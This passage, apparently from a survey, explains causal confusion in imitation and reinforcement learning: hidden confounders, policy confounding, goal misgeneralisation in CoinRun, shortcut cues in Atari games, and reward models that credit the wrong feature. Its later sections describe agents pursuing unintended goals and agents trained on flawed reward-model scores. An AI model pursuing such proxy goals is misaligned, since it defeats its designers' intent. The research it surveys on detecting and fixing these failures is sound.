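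The paper therefore combines the selected inputs with two methods that learn from both the recordings and the robot's own attempts. One, SQIL, gives a reward of one to every step in the expert's recordings and zero to every step the robot takes itself. Reinforcement learning with these rewards teaches the robot to return to situations in the recordings when it strays. The combined methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that used all the inputs almost never succeeded. The researchers built the hidden wind into these environments and knew the diagram, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would work with a partly wrong diagram.

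### When the measurements change

A measurement with error still contains some information, and leaving it out is wasteful if the error stays the same. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers what to do when the error may change. In its medical example, doctors respond to how ill a patient is, but the records contain only laboratory values and vital signs that depend partly on each hospital's equipment. A policy cloned from one hospital's records learns what a given reading meant there and can misinterpret the same reading at another hospital.

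Their method, CausIL, uses the noisy readings during training but not in the final policy. The policy receives only the reliably observed state s, and chooses the action that the expert would take most often if somebody set the state to s and left the hidden condition as it was:

π(s) = the action a that maximises P(expert takes a | do(s)).

This probability averages over how common each hidden condition is in the whole population. It doesn't depend on how the equipment converts a condition into a reading, so new equipment leaves the policy unchanged. The readings provide indirect evidence for estimating the probability from recordings, under assumptions about which variables are independent. In tests that combined real intensive-care data with simulation, Bo and Ghassami found CausIL more robust to changes in equipment than cloning.

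Averaging over the whole population makes the causal policy robust, but it also discards what the state reveals about the hidden condition. Suppose 30% of all patients are severely ill, but 60% of those with low blood pressure are, and doctors give a drug only to the severely ill. For patients with low blood pressure, cloning from blood pressure alone recommends the drug, which matches the doctors' choice 60% of the time. The causal policy withholds it, which matches 40% of the time. Cloning is therefore better if the link between blood pressure and severity stays the same in the new hospital, but the causal policy is safer if that link may disappear.

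### Instrumental variables

Another way to deal with a hidden variable is to find something that affects the input but is unrelated to the hidden variable. Economists call this an instrumental variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a program without data on the season may wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel costs also change the price but have no direct effect on how many people want to fly.

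In these invented figures, raising the price by one euro always loses one sale, and the holidays add 100 sales.

| | Cheap fuel | Expensive fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | €100, 200 sold | €120, 180 sold |
| Holiday | €150, 250 sold | €170, 230 sold |
| Average | €125, 225 sold | €145, 205 sold |

A straight line fitted to the four combinations rises by about 0.7 sales per euro, which has the wrong sign. Comparing the averages gives the right answer because holidays are equally common in both columns. Expensive fuel raises the average price by €20 and lowers average sales by 20, so each extra euro reduces sales by one.

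An instrument must be independent of the hidden variable, affect the input, and affect the outcome only through that input. Fuel costs would fail the first condition if fuel were always more expensive during the holidays.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) apply this to imitation in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. Their method, DML-IL, uses the older part of a recording as the instrument and handles two hidden influences at once. In their drone example, the pilot may turn because of a no-fly zone on a map that the imitator lacks, and the drone may also turn because of a gust of wind that neither the pilot nor the imitator observes. The imitator should reproduce the pilot's turns and ignore those caused by the wind.

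They assume that the recorded action is the expert's intended action plus noise:

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + wₜ,

where sₜ is the observed state, uₜ is what only the expert knows, and wₜ is the noise, with an average of zero. The imitator's best substitute for the intended action is its average given the history hₜ, written π(hₜ). Cloning learns π(hₜ) plus the average noise given the history. That second term isn't zero, because the drone's recent movements reveal which way the wind is blowing. The cloned policy therefore steers as if the gusts had been the pilot's decisions.

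The wind now must be independent of the wind k steps ago. The history up to that earlier moment, hₜ₋ₖ, then meets the three conditions. It is too old to be related to the present wind, it influences where the drone is now, and it affects the present action only through what has happened since. Averaging over everything that could follow the same old history removes the noise, so the policy must satisfy

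E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

The algorithm trains one network to generate possible continuations of an old history, then trains the policy on these continuations instead of the recorded ones. The generated action must not share the random draw that produced the generated history, or the correlation caused by the wind would return.

Shao and colleagues prove that over T steps the imitator's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

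T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the error in satisfying the equation, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c measures how strongly the noise disturbs behaviour. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge can't be inferred from the history. If the drone's past movements contain no information about the no-fly zone, more recordings won't reduce δ. The instrument also weakens as k grows, because an older history is less informative about the present.

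They tested DML-IL on the Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper robots in MuJoCo, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. Only the expert knew the target speed, which varied during the episode, and noise affected both states and actions. DML-IL earned the highest reward of the imitators on all three robots. ResiduIL, an earlier method that removes the noise but doesn't use the history to infer the target speed, came second. Plain cloning learned no meaningful behaviour, with or without history, so history helped only when the method also dealt with the noise. DML-IL's advantage shrank as k increased from 1 to 20, most visibly on Ant and HalfCheetah.

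These environments satisfied the assumptions by design. Shao and colleagues say that the method doesn't suit many medical problems, where hidden influences rarely just add to the action. An engineer must also supply k or an upper limit for it, and data generally can't confirm the choice. The policy keeps some of the noise if the value is too small, and the instrument is weak if it is too large.

### Recording an expert who has to find out

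The lever problem disappears if the recorded expert doesn't know which lever is good. Suppose the expert picks the first lever at random, then stays with the same lever after a win and switches after a loss. Every pull after the first depends only on the previous pull and payout, which are both in the recordings. The expert's choices therefore contain no hidden knowledge, so conditioning on a pull gives the same result as intervening. A cloned policy that follows this rule pulls the good lever 90% of the time from the second pull onwards and earns 0.82 per pull, compared with 0.5 for the policy cloned from the expert who knew the good lever.

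Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2023 that passive training can teach such strategies more generally. An agent that has only seen recordings can learn to experiment first and then use what it finds, even when the cause it discovers was absent from the recordings. This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, whose argument is about experts who act on knowledge hidden from the imitator.

The agent must be free to experiment when deployed and able to see the results. The recordings must also show somebody experimenting. A driver who can see the tail lights has no reason to test whether the car ahead is braking, so recordings of that driver contain no such tests for an imitator to copy.

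## Reinforcement learners misled by their own habits

Unlike an imitator trained on recordings, a reinforcement learner can experiment and see the results. But once it finds a good route, it experiments less and less and keeps to that route, so its own behaviour creates correlations that hold only there.

### A corridor with a key and a door

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid world called Key2Door. A key lies at the left end of a corridor, and a door stands at the right end. The agent observes the number of its cell and whether it has the key, and it can move left or right. It earns one point for reaching the door only if it has the key, and it loses 0.01 points with each step.

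Every training episode starts in cell 2. The best policy goes left to fetch the key and then right to the door, so an agent that follows it always has the key in cell 3 and beyond. In those cells, the network can rely on the cell number and ignore the key indicator without losing any reward. If an episode then starts in cell 6, next to the door, the agent goes straight to the door without the key and earns nothing.

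Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, had named this problem policy confounding. Their definition concerns a representation Φ(s), the part of the state s that the network uses. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and some action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. On the right, the do-operator extends this to every state with the same values of the variables in Φ, including states the policy never visits.

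Suppose Φ is the cell number alone. Under the best policy, moving right from cell 6 always earns the point. If someone places the agent in cell 6, the same move earns one point or nothing, depending on whether the agent holds the key. The two sides differ because the policy influences both where the agent is and whether it holds the key, so the policy confounds this representation. If Φ includes both the cell and the key, the two sides agree.

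Suau and colleagues prove that a representation is confounded if it omits a variable that the task requires but the policy makes unnecessary. A policy can also make an irrelevant variable sufficient for choosing actions. If an agent always takes the same route through a maze, its position can be worked out from the time since it started, so a network could choose every move using only a clock. Suau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which game-playing agents used an on-screen timer or background clouds in this way.

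### Training on one policy's data or on many

Suau and colleagues tested agents in three grid worlds. Their version of Key2Door doesn't show whether the agent holds the key, so the agent has to remember where it has been. In Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. Agents learn to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, and from then on their position identifies the right goal. In the test, a patch of ice makes them slip from one path to the other. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column, but the best route stays in the top row. The test blocks that route and forces the agent into the bottom row.

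They compared two standard algorithms over ten training runs each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is on-policy, meaning it updates the policy only with experience that the current policy has collected. DQN (deep Q-network) is off-policy. It stores experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, including experience from earlier policies.

In all three worlds, PPO's test performance rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. DQN kept doing well in the tests long after it had found the best route. Its replay buffer contained early, clumsy episodes in which position and key, or position and signal, were not correlated. DAgger benefits similarly from keeping its earlier data.

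Suau and colleagues tested what the PPO network had learned in Frozen T-Maze by giving it the same history twice, once with the colour of the signal reversed. After 10,000 training steps, the reversal strongly affected the network's choice of goal at the far end of the upper path. After 100,000 steps, the reversal no longer affected that choice and had an effect only at the start. The network had learned to use the signal correctly and then stopped using it to choose the goal, while its training score stayed high.

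Older data helps only while it remains in the replay buffer. In Frozen T-Maze, DQN kept its test performance with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its performance declined with a buffer of 10,000. Continued exploration also helped in this task. The DQN agent with the smaller buffer did well when it kept taking random actions 10% of the time, and PPO stopped deteriorating when random actions replaced 20% of its choices.

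Noise didn't solve the problem in Key2Door, probably because a little noise almost never produces the informative case. In the 2025 corridor, where the agent has two possible actions, replacing 20% of its choices with random ones sends it the wrong way at 10% of its steps. At that rate, fewer than two episodes in 10,000 would include the informative case, in which the agent wanders from cell 2 to cell 6 before fetching the key. More noise would produce more such episodes, but too much can change which policy is best.

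### How the advantage function weakens the habit

On-policy training doesn't always have this effect. Suau found that much depends on the score that weights each update. A policy-gradient method such as PPO makes an action more or less likely in proportion to its score. The simplest score is the Q-value Q(s, a), the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Most methods use the advantage instead, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average:

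A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s)).

Here V(Φ(s)) is the average Q-value over all states and actions that share the representation Φ(s). Engineers subtract it to make the updates less noisy.

Let P be the probability of a particular state and action, given the representation, and let Q̃ be the average Q-value of all the other combinations with the same representation. Then V = P·Q + (1 − P)·Q̃, and subtracting this from Q gives

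A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃).

The factor 1 − P reduces the score of combinations that the policy produces often. The table shows Suau's figures for moving right from cell 6 when the network uses only the cell number, and the factor calculated from them.

| Probability of the best action | Visits to cell 6 with key | Q-value with key | 1 − P with key | Advantage with key | Q-value without key | Advantage without key |
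|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0.58 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

Under the policy in the last row, a thousand moves to the door with the key push the network towards "go right in cell 6" with a total weight of 1,000 if it trains on Q-values and 6 if it trains on advantages. A single move to the door without the key has a weight of 0 with Q-values and almost −1 with advantages.

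From the first row to the last, the advantage of moving right with the key falls about fiftyfold. The factor 1 − P accounts for only about a sixfold drop, and the rest comes from the smaller difference between the Q-values. A good policy quickly makes up for a step to the left, so the alternatives to moving right become almost as valuable.

Subtracting V leaves the exact gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all actions in a state add up to one, so raising one lowers the others, and a score that is the same for every action cancels out on average. With unlimited data, Q-values and advantages would give the same update.

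Advantages give more weight to rare cases, but only if those cases occur in the data, and a real, finite batch may contain no visit to cell 6 without the key. Training on such a batch with Q-values strongly reinforces the habit, with no examples to counteract it. Training on it with advantages hardly changes the policy, so the network can keep what it learned earlier about the key.

Suau tested this with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in the same three worlds, now with the key visible in Key2Door. Over ten runs each, agents trained on advantages did well off their usual route, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly. The paper presents the results as learning curves, without final scores. The agents trained on advantages also kept responding to the key, the signal and the row, while those trained on Q-values learned to mostly ignore them. In Frozen T-Maze, the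 advantage-trained agent kept using several equally short routes, so more varied experience may explain some of its success.

These results seem to contradict the 2023 experiments, in which PPO failed although it uses advantages by default. Suau suspects that it failed because the advantages were normalised. Most versions of PPO subtract the mean of each batch's advantages and divide by their standard deviation, which removes the scaling.

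If a batch contained only visits to cell 6 with the key, under the policy in the table's last row, nine moves in ten would go right, with an advantage of 0.006, and the tenth would go left, with an advantage of −0.044. Normalisation would raise the advantage of moving right to about 0.33, more than it was under the random policy in the first row. In the experiments, PPO with normalised advantages again did poorly in the tests.

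Larger batches, which are more likely to include the informative cases, improved the test performance of agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

Suau and colleagues designed these worlds to expose policy confounding, and Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. The formula also assumes that the Q-values come at least partly from the rewards of actual episodes. If they come only from the estimates of a network that ignores the key, they don't depend on the key either, and the formula no longer holds in this form.

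### Finding the informative cases in a log

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed log of states, actions, rewards and next states, with no new experiments. Unlike cloning, it can favour the actions that led to more reward, but it depends on the log containing cases where a misleading cue fails.

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied logs that contain such cases but very few of them. Their method, active sampling, shows these cases to the network more often:

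1. Train several value networks on experiences drawn uniformly from the log.
2. For each logged experience, let every network estimate the advantage of an action, and measure how much the estimates vary.
3. Draw experiences for further training in proportion to this variance, and update the variances regularly.

Networks that have all learned the cue should agree where it works and disagree more where it fails. Gupta and colleagues compared the networks' advantages rather than their Q-values, because two networks' Q-values can differ by a constant and still imply the same choices. They also tried sampling experiences in proportion to the network's prediction error. All versions used conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that discourages the agent from overrating actions missing from the log.

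Their first test, Traffic-World, resembles the brake-light example. A car on a grid has to follow other vehicles and obey a traffic light, and a tile in the corner turns yellow whenever the vehicle ahead has to stop. Stopping only when the tile is yellow is the best action in 98% of the logged data. The test cases included a red light with the tile off and a green light with the tile on.

With uniform sampling, the agent eventually learned the traffic rules, but it took four times as many training steps as an agent that never saw the tile. Sampling by variance removed nearly all of this delay. After the first pass through the log, cases where the recorded car moved forward despite a yellow tile ranked around the 98th percentile for variance, so variance sampling was selecting the right examples. Sampling by prediction error gave very different results from one run to the next.

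The second log came from a maze game, with the goal in the top right corner in 6,000 episodes and in a random place in only 200. In mazes with random goals, active sampling matched the best result of uniform sampling in half as many training steps, but the final rewards were similar. The agents trained by uniform sampling could still reach the corner of difficult mazes, so they had learned to navigate but had mistaken the goal.

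In a version of the Atari racing game Enduro with the previous action drawn on the screen, active sampling also improved the final result by about 40%. Agents trained by active sampling on 70% of the logged data outperformed agents trained by uniform sampling on all of it. Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data with the same imbalance is unlikely to solve the problem.

The method learned faster when its estimates of uncertainty were better. Even a group of three networks learned faster from experiences chosen by ten networks than from experiences it chose itself. Updating the variance only for experiences in the current batch saved computation, but doubled the number of training steps needed in Enduro.

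The Enduro result doesn't show how common the problem is. Gupta and colleagues tried 20 Atari games, and the on-screen action caused confusion in only a few of them. They chose Enduro because the harm there was consistent.

They also decided when to stop training by measuring reward in the environment, and for Traffic-World and the maze they built test situations around the known cue. In the maze, testing with the same mixture of goals as the log would have suggested stopping after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, before the agents trained by uniform sampling had learned to look for the goal elsewhere. An engineer who doesn't know the cue could therefore stop too early. Sampling by prediction error can also keep selecting experiences that no network could predict because they contain random noise.

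### Creating combinations that never occurred

Active sampling can't select counterexamples if the cue never fails in the data. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, create the missing combinations artificially. Their agent learns online, by acting in a simulator and storing its experience, but its training environment may still contain no counterexamples.

In one of their driving tasks, the roads are busy by day and empty in the evening because of human activity, a confounder the agent doesn't observe. The test reverses this pattern. Methods for robust reinforcement learning usually prepare an agent for small random changes in its observations. But the change from an empty evening road to a busy one is large, and noise large enough to cover it would also produce many impossible situations.

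Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, alters some of the stored experiences before the agent trains on them:

1. Pick a stored state and one of its variables i, such as brightness.
2. In a batch of other stored states, find one that differs strongly in this variable and little in the rest. In symbols, choose the state k with the largest value of (sᵢ − sₖ,ᵢ)² / Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sⱼ − sₖ,ⱼ)².
3. Copy the value of variable i from state k into the first state.
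4. Use a learned model to predict the reward and next state for the new combination, and train the policy on a mixture of real and altered experiences.

The model includes a learned graph of which variables influence which. A penalty on the number of links makes the model less likely to use brightness to predict what the other cars will do.

The table gives average rewards, scaled so that the basic algorithm, SAC (soft actor-critic), scores 1 in the training environment. The "active sampling" column gives results for Ding and colleagues' adaptation of Gupta and colleagues' method.

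| Task | What changes in the test | SAC | Active sampling | RSC-SAC | RSC-SAC in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Time of day and traffic | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | Other car slows down instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrian ignores the traffic light | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks are fast and motorcycles slow | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
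| Lift | Colour and position of a cube | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Relative position of cube and plate | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | Shape of the dirt and position of a cube | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Height of the handle and distance of the door | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

RSC-SAC scored 0.91 on average in the changed environments, compared with 0.40 for SAC and 0.38 for active sampling. It lost little performance in the training environment, though it learned more slowly. Active sampling probably failed because the correlation almost always held in these training environments, unlike in the logs from its own experiments. Training with random noise often did no better than SAC. On Lift, Gaussian noise lowered the test score from 0.58 to 0.31.

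On Behavior, the score fell from 1.02 to 0.66 without the altered states, to 0.51 without the graph and to 0.41 without the model. The method worked well when it altered between 20% and 70% of each batch, but above 80% it did badly even in the training environment.

Copying one variable at a time can also break a real causal link, for example by giving a car a speed that doesn't fit the rest of the scene. Ding and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested the method only on lists of at most 110 numbers, not on images.

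The model also has to predict what happens in situations the agent has never experienced. In Key2Door, the method could take the key away from an agent in cell 6. But the model could not learn that the door gives no reward without the key unless the agent had at some point reached the door without it.

A more direct solution is to remove the misleading input, if it is known. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalPPO, a version of PPO that "ignores spurious features by construction". The paper reports a "gap reduction" of 99.8–100% on three variants of CartPole, the pole-balancing task, with added spurious features. The designer has to specify which features are spurious, so the result shows how well the agent performs when given that information.

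## Game agents that pursue or track the wrong object

In Key2Door, the agent's own habits made the key indicator seem unnecessary. Designers can cause the same problem by making every training level alike. The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can play levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left, must get past obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right.

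### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right end of each level. For the test, they moved it to random places that the character could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

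Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. Their formal definition requires a low test reward and a path that is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of "devices", which only react to what is in front of them. They tested the definition on scripted paths in a small grid world. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a random policy. They say the calculation is impractical for larger games.

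An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that even their agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin.

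When getting the coin and reaching the end always happen together, the training images, actions and rewards are the same whichever one the designer wanted, so the algorithm learns the same policy. Which rule it learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the training reward had favoured neither colour nor shape.

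Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and a larger share reduced it further. At the 41% miss rate, an agent that ignored the coin in those levels would lose only 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.8%, of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An agent trained in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could lie during training, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

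Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent had learned instead. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

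### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A misleading object can also be part of the original game. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found one in ordinary Pong, where the previous action isn't drawn on the screen (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). They built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions people can read. In these agents, a program lists the objects in the game and calculates relations such as the distance between two of them, and a decision tree uses these to choose the action.

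In Pong, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay, so its position is an effect of the ball's position, as the brake light is an effect of braking. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers.

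To test this, they made the opponent invisible but let it continue to play. SCoBots and ordinary image-based agents both fell to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, along with details such as colour, and trained them again. These agents scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent. (Scores run from −21 to 21.)

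Hiding an object also gives the network an unfamiliar picture, which could itself cause mistakes. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that keeps everything visible. It presents a set of Atari games altered by overwriting values in the game's memory while it runs. In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, just when the agent has to work out where the ball is going. The score of an agent trained with PPO on the original game fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Another agent, trained on the altered version, scored 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game too difficult to learn.

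### What other altered games reveal

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended these tests to six algorithms and 17 games. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games. The table gives some of the scores for three of the algorithms before and after a change to the game. IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the game at once and uses a larger image network than DQN.

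| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

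Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, but the drop in Breakout may have another cause. In Pong, a cue that used to follow the ball stopped doing so, and every algorithm except IMPALA lost at least 18 points. In Breakout, a network that has never seen a red ball may fail to recognise it, even if the network never relied on a misleading cue.

The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence of a shortcut. The player is supposed to climb to a captive young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues note that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Removing the monkeys removes the reward that the agents had correctly learned to collect. In the earlier *HackAtari* experiments, PPO scored zero in the version without monkeys, even when trained on that version.

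Blüml and colleagues also recruited more than 120 people to play 15 of the games, each with one change. Average scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and agents, because the players were still learning and always played the altered version last, after about half an hour of practice. The researchers had also chosen changes that lowered most agents' scores and that they expected people to handle well.

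Agents that received a list of objects instead of an image coped well with new colours. But the list didn't identify which objects to follow, and most of these agents still did badly when the objects behaved differently. SCoBots were the most robust, losing less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games.

### Scoreboards and clouds

Agents can also rely on parts of the picture that don't affect how the game works, which Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, in which the agent earns reward by moving right. A timer in the corner shows how long the level has lasted, which indicates how far Sonic has probably come. The clouds also move backwards as he advances.

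Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. An agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When they covered the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose 8% with one network, from 1,052 to 1,141, and 11% with another, from 1,130 to 1,250. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Covering the scoreboard removed one cue, but the clouds and other background textures remained.

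They describe the general problem by writing the observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state of the game, f produces the features that mean the same in every level, g_θ produces those that change from level to level, and h combines them into a picture. In a simple linear control task, f(s) and g_θ(s) each contained the whole state. Like the cup and the bowl that always stood side by side, the two were interchangeable in a single training level, but only f(s) is still reliable in a new one.

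For a one-step version of this task, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights doesn't remove the part of the controller that relies on g_θ. In the longer task, performance on new levels got worse as they added irrelevant inputs. Extra linear layers reduced this decline, even though they didn't let the controller represent any new rules.

### Why saliency maps are weak evidence

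Song and colleagues first noticed the scoreboard's influence on a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's output. One way to make such a map is to blur one small patch of the image at a time and measure how much the output changes.

Saliency maps can help find suspicious cues. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents trained to imitate an expert, with "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control agents had random hint pixels. The maps clearly distinguished the two groups in all three games tested.

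Maps are harder to interpret when researchers haven't deliberately added the cue. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a competent player would also watch. They correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the agent was using it to locate the ball. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. This didn't show whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, so they needed the permeable wall to find out.

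*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues examined a popular claim about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and saliency maps highlight it, so observers had concluded that agents learn to aim at tunnels. The researchers mirrored the bricks, in one version together with the ball and paddle, and made new maps. The highlighting didn't move with the tunnel, so the presence of a tunnel couldn't explain it. This is evidence against the usual interpretation of the maps, though it doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels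 in some positions.

Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game instead of the pixels. Blurring a patch creates a picture the game would never draw, so a network's response to it may be poor evidence of how the network behaves in normal play. If an experimenter moves an object inside the game, the game draws a consistent picture. The experimenter can also let the agent keep playing and see whether it follows the object, which a saliency map of a single frame cannot show.

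Changing the game can also mislead, because a change may affect more than the experimenter intended. Atrey and colleagues call such a change a "fat-hand" intervention. The Pong result is convincing because several tests support it. The decision tree shows directly that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle, hiding or stopping the opponent ruins the agent's play, and agents trained without that cue play well.

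### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Placing some coins elsewhere works, but a designer who hasn't thought of the wrong goal won't know to do so. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an algorithm look for the informative levels. The regret of a policy π in level θ is the reward it fails to obtain there:

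G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret if the cheese is there, and high regret if the cheese is somewhere else.

Standard training maximises the average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose the intended goal and the wrong one conflict in a share α of the levels, and the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average reward by at most α. Training that gets within ε of the best possible average may therefore produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε.

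Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to select levels where the policy's regret is high, and trains the policy to reduce it. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has regret of at most ε in every level, including those with the cheese in an unusual place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of small maze. In two, the goal was to reach cheese, which usually lay in the top left corner in one and on a dish in the other. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had many more chests than keys. With standard training, agents learned the right goal in the corner and chest mazes only when about 10% of levels were informative, compared with about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods worked at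 1% in the corner maze.

The best method was ACCEL, which keeps a collection of high-regret levels and makes small edits to them. When it could calculate regret exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. But this calculation requires a program that can solve each maze. Without one, ACCEL estimates the best possible reward in a level from the highest reward the agent has achieved there. When a maze had many keys and few chests, the agent rarely got a high reward by chance, so the estimate of its regret was too low. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than standard training in the chest maze.

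The adversary also has to be able to produce informative levels. When the training mixture contained no such levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. The reward must be correct in these rare levels, because otherwise the method would concentrate training on the designer's mistakes.

*CoinRun* presents an algorithm for cases where the agent gets no reward information on the levels that separate the coin from the end of the level. Its ACE agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning, without reward information, on levels with the coin elsewhere. In one example, it went back for a coin where the standard agent had got stuck.

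## Reward models that credit the wrong feature

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. For many tasks, nobody can write down a correct reward, so engineers train a reward model to predict which of two behaviours a person would choose. The reward model can rely on a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour, and an agent trained on its scores then pursues that feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and describes it as causal confusion during reward learning.

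### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person looks at two behaviours, A and B, such as two robot movements or two answers to a question, and picks the better one. The reward model r gives each behaviour a score, and training adjusts the scores until they account for the choices. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

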